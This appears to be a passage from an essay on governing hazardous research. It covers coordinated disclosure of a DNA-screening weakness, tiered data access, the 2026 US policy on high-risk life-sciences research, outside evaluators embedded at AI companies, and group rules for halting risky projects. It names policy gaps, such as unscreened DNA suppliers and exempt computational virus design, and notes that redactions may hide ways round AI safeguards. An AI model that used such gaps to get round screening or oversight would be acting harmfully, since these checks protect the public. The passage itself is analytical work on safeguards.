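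The researchers borrowed their procedure from computer security. For ten months they worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the software, and they published only after companies had widely adopted the repairs. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to reveal. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint.

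In the end *Science* printed the paper, but the team gave the sensitive data and software to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Applicants for access must provide their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a promise of secrecy. Under the rules, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

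Coordinated disclosure suited this case because a limited number of companies could install the repair. Waiting ten months was still risky, since the AI tools were open-source and someone else could have found the same weakness in the meantime. Managed access also gives outsiders a way to check the work, which they lacked at first in the botulinum case. But the evidence that the arrangement works comes mainly from its designers. Horvitz gives no figures on how many people have applied, how long they waited or how many the committee refused. Those figures would help show whether other scientists can check the work in practice.

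Better software also can't catch dangerous orders that nobody screens. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a workable American system for federally funded science and calls on Congress to extend it to everyone else. Until Congress does, an attacker has a reason to look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Others want to extend managed access to AI tools and data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this with a proposal in *Science* to restrict some biological data, and notes that both plans leave most data open and call for regular reassessment. In August 2026 RAND also recommended protecting the most dangerous datasets. Steph Guerra, RAND's lead author, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for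 safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that open academic data worried her more than companies' data, which are mostly restricted already. Owens points out that new restrictions could slow science. They would probably burden researchers at little-known institutions most, because their credentials are harder to check. NTI's plan makes fair access for legitimate researchers one of its two basic principles, but a committee would still have to decide who counts as legitimate.

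### Journals and the American government

In February 2003, after the anthrax letters had raised fears of bioterrorism, a group of journal editors and scientists issued a statement on publication and security. They accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and that the journal should then either refuse to publish it or have the authors change it. The American Society for Microbiology also requires its journals' peer reviewers to alert editors to dual-use concerns.

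The statement left each editor to judge alone, so a paper that one journal refused could still appear in another, as the horsepox paper did. Editors didn't always welcome outside advice. In 2005 the US government's biosecurity advisory board approved a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, wrote that year that he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

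American rules now focus on the stage before funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the earlier policies on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It ends federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one, and that could also have serious consequences for society. Those consequences include information hazards. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms.

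Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the ban or could do so. If it could, a committee of at least five people at their institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. A single independent federal body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency that would fund it. If funded work unexpectedly turns out to be of the dangerous kind, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

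This is much closer to what Lewis and colleagues recommend than the late review of the influenza papers was, but it leaves large gaps. A private company's research is mostly outside the policy unless it takes federal money, so the ban would not have applied to the horsepox project's funding. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves foreign countries or organisations on a list of concern, so researchers can train an AI model to design viruses without coming under the policy until they plan to make a virus. The policy merely suggests that journals consider stricter review.

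Critics also worry about the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that it would prefer investment in safe facilities and training to a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could cause confusion. One of them is the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's Chinese article *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a co-author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

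Huxiu also reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that is right, the screen has been catching much work with little potential for a global catastrophe. The suspension lasts until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the new reviews. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees.

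### AI companies and their outside evaluators

AI researchers traditionally published almost everything, and companies have moved away from this without agreeing on a common rule. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, hardware and training method secret, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell which reason mattered more. Connor Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2 as a student, later co-founded the AI company Conjecture. Its policy is to classify information as secret, private or public and to tell staff only what they need for their work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors consider how their papers might harm society, and an ethics board reviews some of them.

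All these decisions depend on what a company knows about its own models, and outsiders have had little chance to check that knowledge. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to what Anthropic employees have. It compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

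OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements let evaluators examine dangerous details without the company having to publish them, which addresses one of the hardest problems in consultation. But the evaluators only advise and report, and the company still decides what to release. Each company also has some control over what the public reads. A redaction might legitimately hide how to get round a safeguard or illegitimately hide that the safeguard doesn't work, and a reader who sees only a black bar can't tell which. It would help if evaluators could always publish their overall conclusion, the number of redactions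 and the type of reason for each. OpenAI's right to request a delay in publication matters most just before a release, because a warning that appears a month later can no longer affect the decision.

Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas these evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it. Dario Amodei's November proposal for legislation would change that. METR works with both companies, so if its staff overlook a kind of danger, both may miss it.

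### Advice to individuals and funders

Someone with no review board can follow 80,000 Hours' advice to show their plan to informed people in the field, try to reach agreement about its value, and drop it if a significant minority still thinks it would do significant harm.

The effect of this rule depends on what counts as an objection. Suppose that any two of five people in the model of the curse can stop a plan. If they object whenever their estimate is below zero, a plan worth −1 goes ahead only 0.3% of the time, but they also stop a plan worth +1 about 18% of the time. If they instead object only when their estimate is below −1, and the plan needs at least one supporter, the bad plan goes ahead about 15% of the time, compared with 58% if everyone acts alone, and the good plan fails only about 0.5% of the time. 80,000 Hours therefore has good reason to insist on distinguishing colleagues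 who think a plan is harmful from those who think it is useless, because some people will find any project unexciting and their indifference is a weak reason to stop it.

For catastrophic risks, though, 15% may be far too many harmful plans to let through, and a single well-argued warning of disaster should be enough to pause an irreversible act. The rule also works only if the objectors are informed. 80,000 Hours suggests giving more weight to people with a good record of similar judgements than to those with impressive titles, and says a random uninformed critic usually isn't a cause for concern.

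A project that nobody is pursuing may be a real opportunity, or others may have tried it and failed, or rejected it because of a flaw that a newcomer can't see. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to find out which. Suppose groups who examine a harmful project turn it down 80% of the time, and turn down a good one 40% of the time. If three groups have independently examined the project and all refused, their refusals are eight times as likely if it is harmful as if it is good. If none of the three considered it, their inaction is no evidence either way. A newcomer should therefore ask how many people looked at the idea seriously, and whether they rejected it as dangerous, ineffective or merely too expensive.

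Funders can require applicants to say who else has turned them down and why. Without that information, an applicant needs to find only one funder that is too optimistic, as with journals. But if funders share only their verdicts, the others may repeat one funder's mistake, and a good project may never get a fair hearing. Funders should therefore share their reasons too, so that each can judge them for itself. A funder can also pay for safeguards, such as a reviewer from another discipline, or make a grant on the condition that work stops if certain results appear.

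Going ahead after hearing objections is sometimes right, but other people still need to be persuaded. 80,000 Hours uses Semmelweis as a warning. Infections on his ward fell sharply once doctors washed their hands, but he quarrelled with colleagues and communicated badly, and the hospital demoted him. Doctors abandoned the practice, and thousands more patients died over the following decades.

### How careful procedures go wrong

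This advice may mostly influence people who are already cautious, as 80,000 Hours expects of its own warnings. One remedy is to require anyone who recommends withholding a finding to estimate what would be lost by keeping it secret, in the same units as the danger of publishing it. Institutions' penalties can also make researchers too cautious. Under the new American policy, reviewers may audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous, but there is no similar audit for work wrongly reported as dangerous. Researchers can lose funding for missing a danger but not for reporting one that doesn't exist, so the safest course for their careers is to report anything doubtful or avoid the subject.

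Insiders can also use review to protect their influence or hold back competitors. Written reasons help prevent this only if someone outside the committee can read them. A refused applicant should be able to appeal to a reviewer who took no part in the first decision and can see the restricted material. Committees could also publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse and how long they take, without revealing anything hazardous. These figures would show where to look for unfair refusals, for example if one committee refused 60% of requests and a similar one refused 10%.

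Neither measure helps if all the reviewers make the same mistake. At the 2019 meeting on mirror life, another synthetic biologist would have added much less than a first immunologist. Similarly, four organisations that run similar tests on an AI model may provide little more assurance than one. When reviewers all agree, a useful check is to ask each separately what convinced them. If they all name the same paper or test, the group has little more evidence than one person would.

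Some people will ignore the procedure, and the restraint of careful laboratories may then only let a careless one publish first. Colleagues who learn that a laboratory plans to ignore it should contact the laboratory privately before criticising it in public, and then turn to its funder or journal. They can also give defenders the information early in case these efforts fail. Controls on materials have the advantage that they don't depend on the buyer's goodwill. A DNA company that screens every order will check a reckless scientist's order as well as a terrorist's.

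Consultation should end when the expected harm from seeking another opinion exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose another opinion has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and a change would save 1,000 lives on average. The expected benefit is 100 lives. Suppose also that getting the opinion takes two weeks, with 20 deaths for each week of delay, and adds a 2% risk of a leak that would cause 2,000 deaths. The expected loss is 80 lives, 40 from the delay and 40 from the leak, so the opinion is worth getting. If the next adviser is only half as likely to change the decision, the expected benefit falls to 50 lives but the expected loss is still 80, so it is time to decide. Real figures will be much rougher, but the same comparison applies.

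### Questions to work through

1. Could this work produce a dangerous result, and is there a safer way to learn the same thing? If the danger is too great, stop before there is anything to hide.
2. Who else has the finding or could carry out the project? If they have held back, find out whether they considered it and what put them off.
3. Which two or three people could best show that this judgement is wrong? Include someone from another field and someone with nothing to gain, and reveal no more than they need.
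4. Does any informed person expect serious harm, as opposed to failure or wasted money? If so, find out what evidence would settle the disagreement.
5. Who could use the information, how soon would they find it anyway, and can defenders act first?
6. Which form of release reaches the people who need the information while leaving the most room to correct a mistake?
7. What are the reasons, who has written them down, and who will review the decision on what date?
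8. Would another opinion probably be worth more than the delay and the risk of a leak? If not, stop consulting. Act if the case still looks good after allowing for everyone else's judgement. If the act is irreversible and an informed person still expects a catastrophe, hold back, tell those who can prepare a defence, and keep to the review date.
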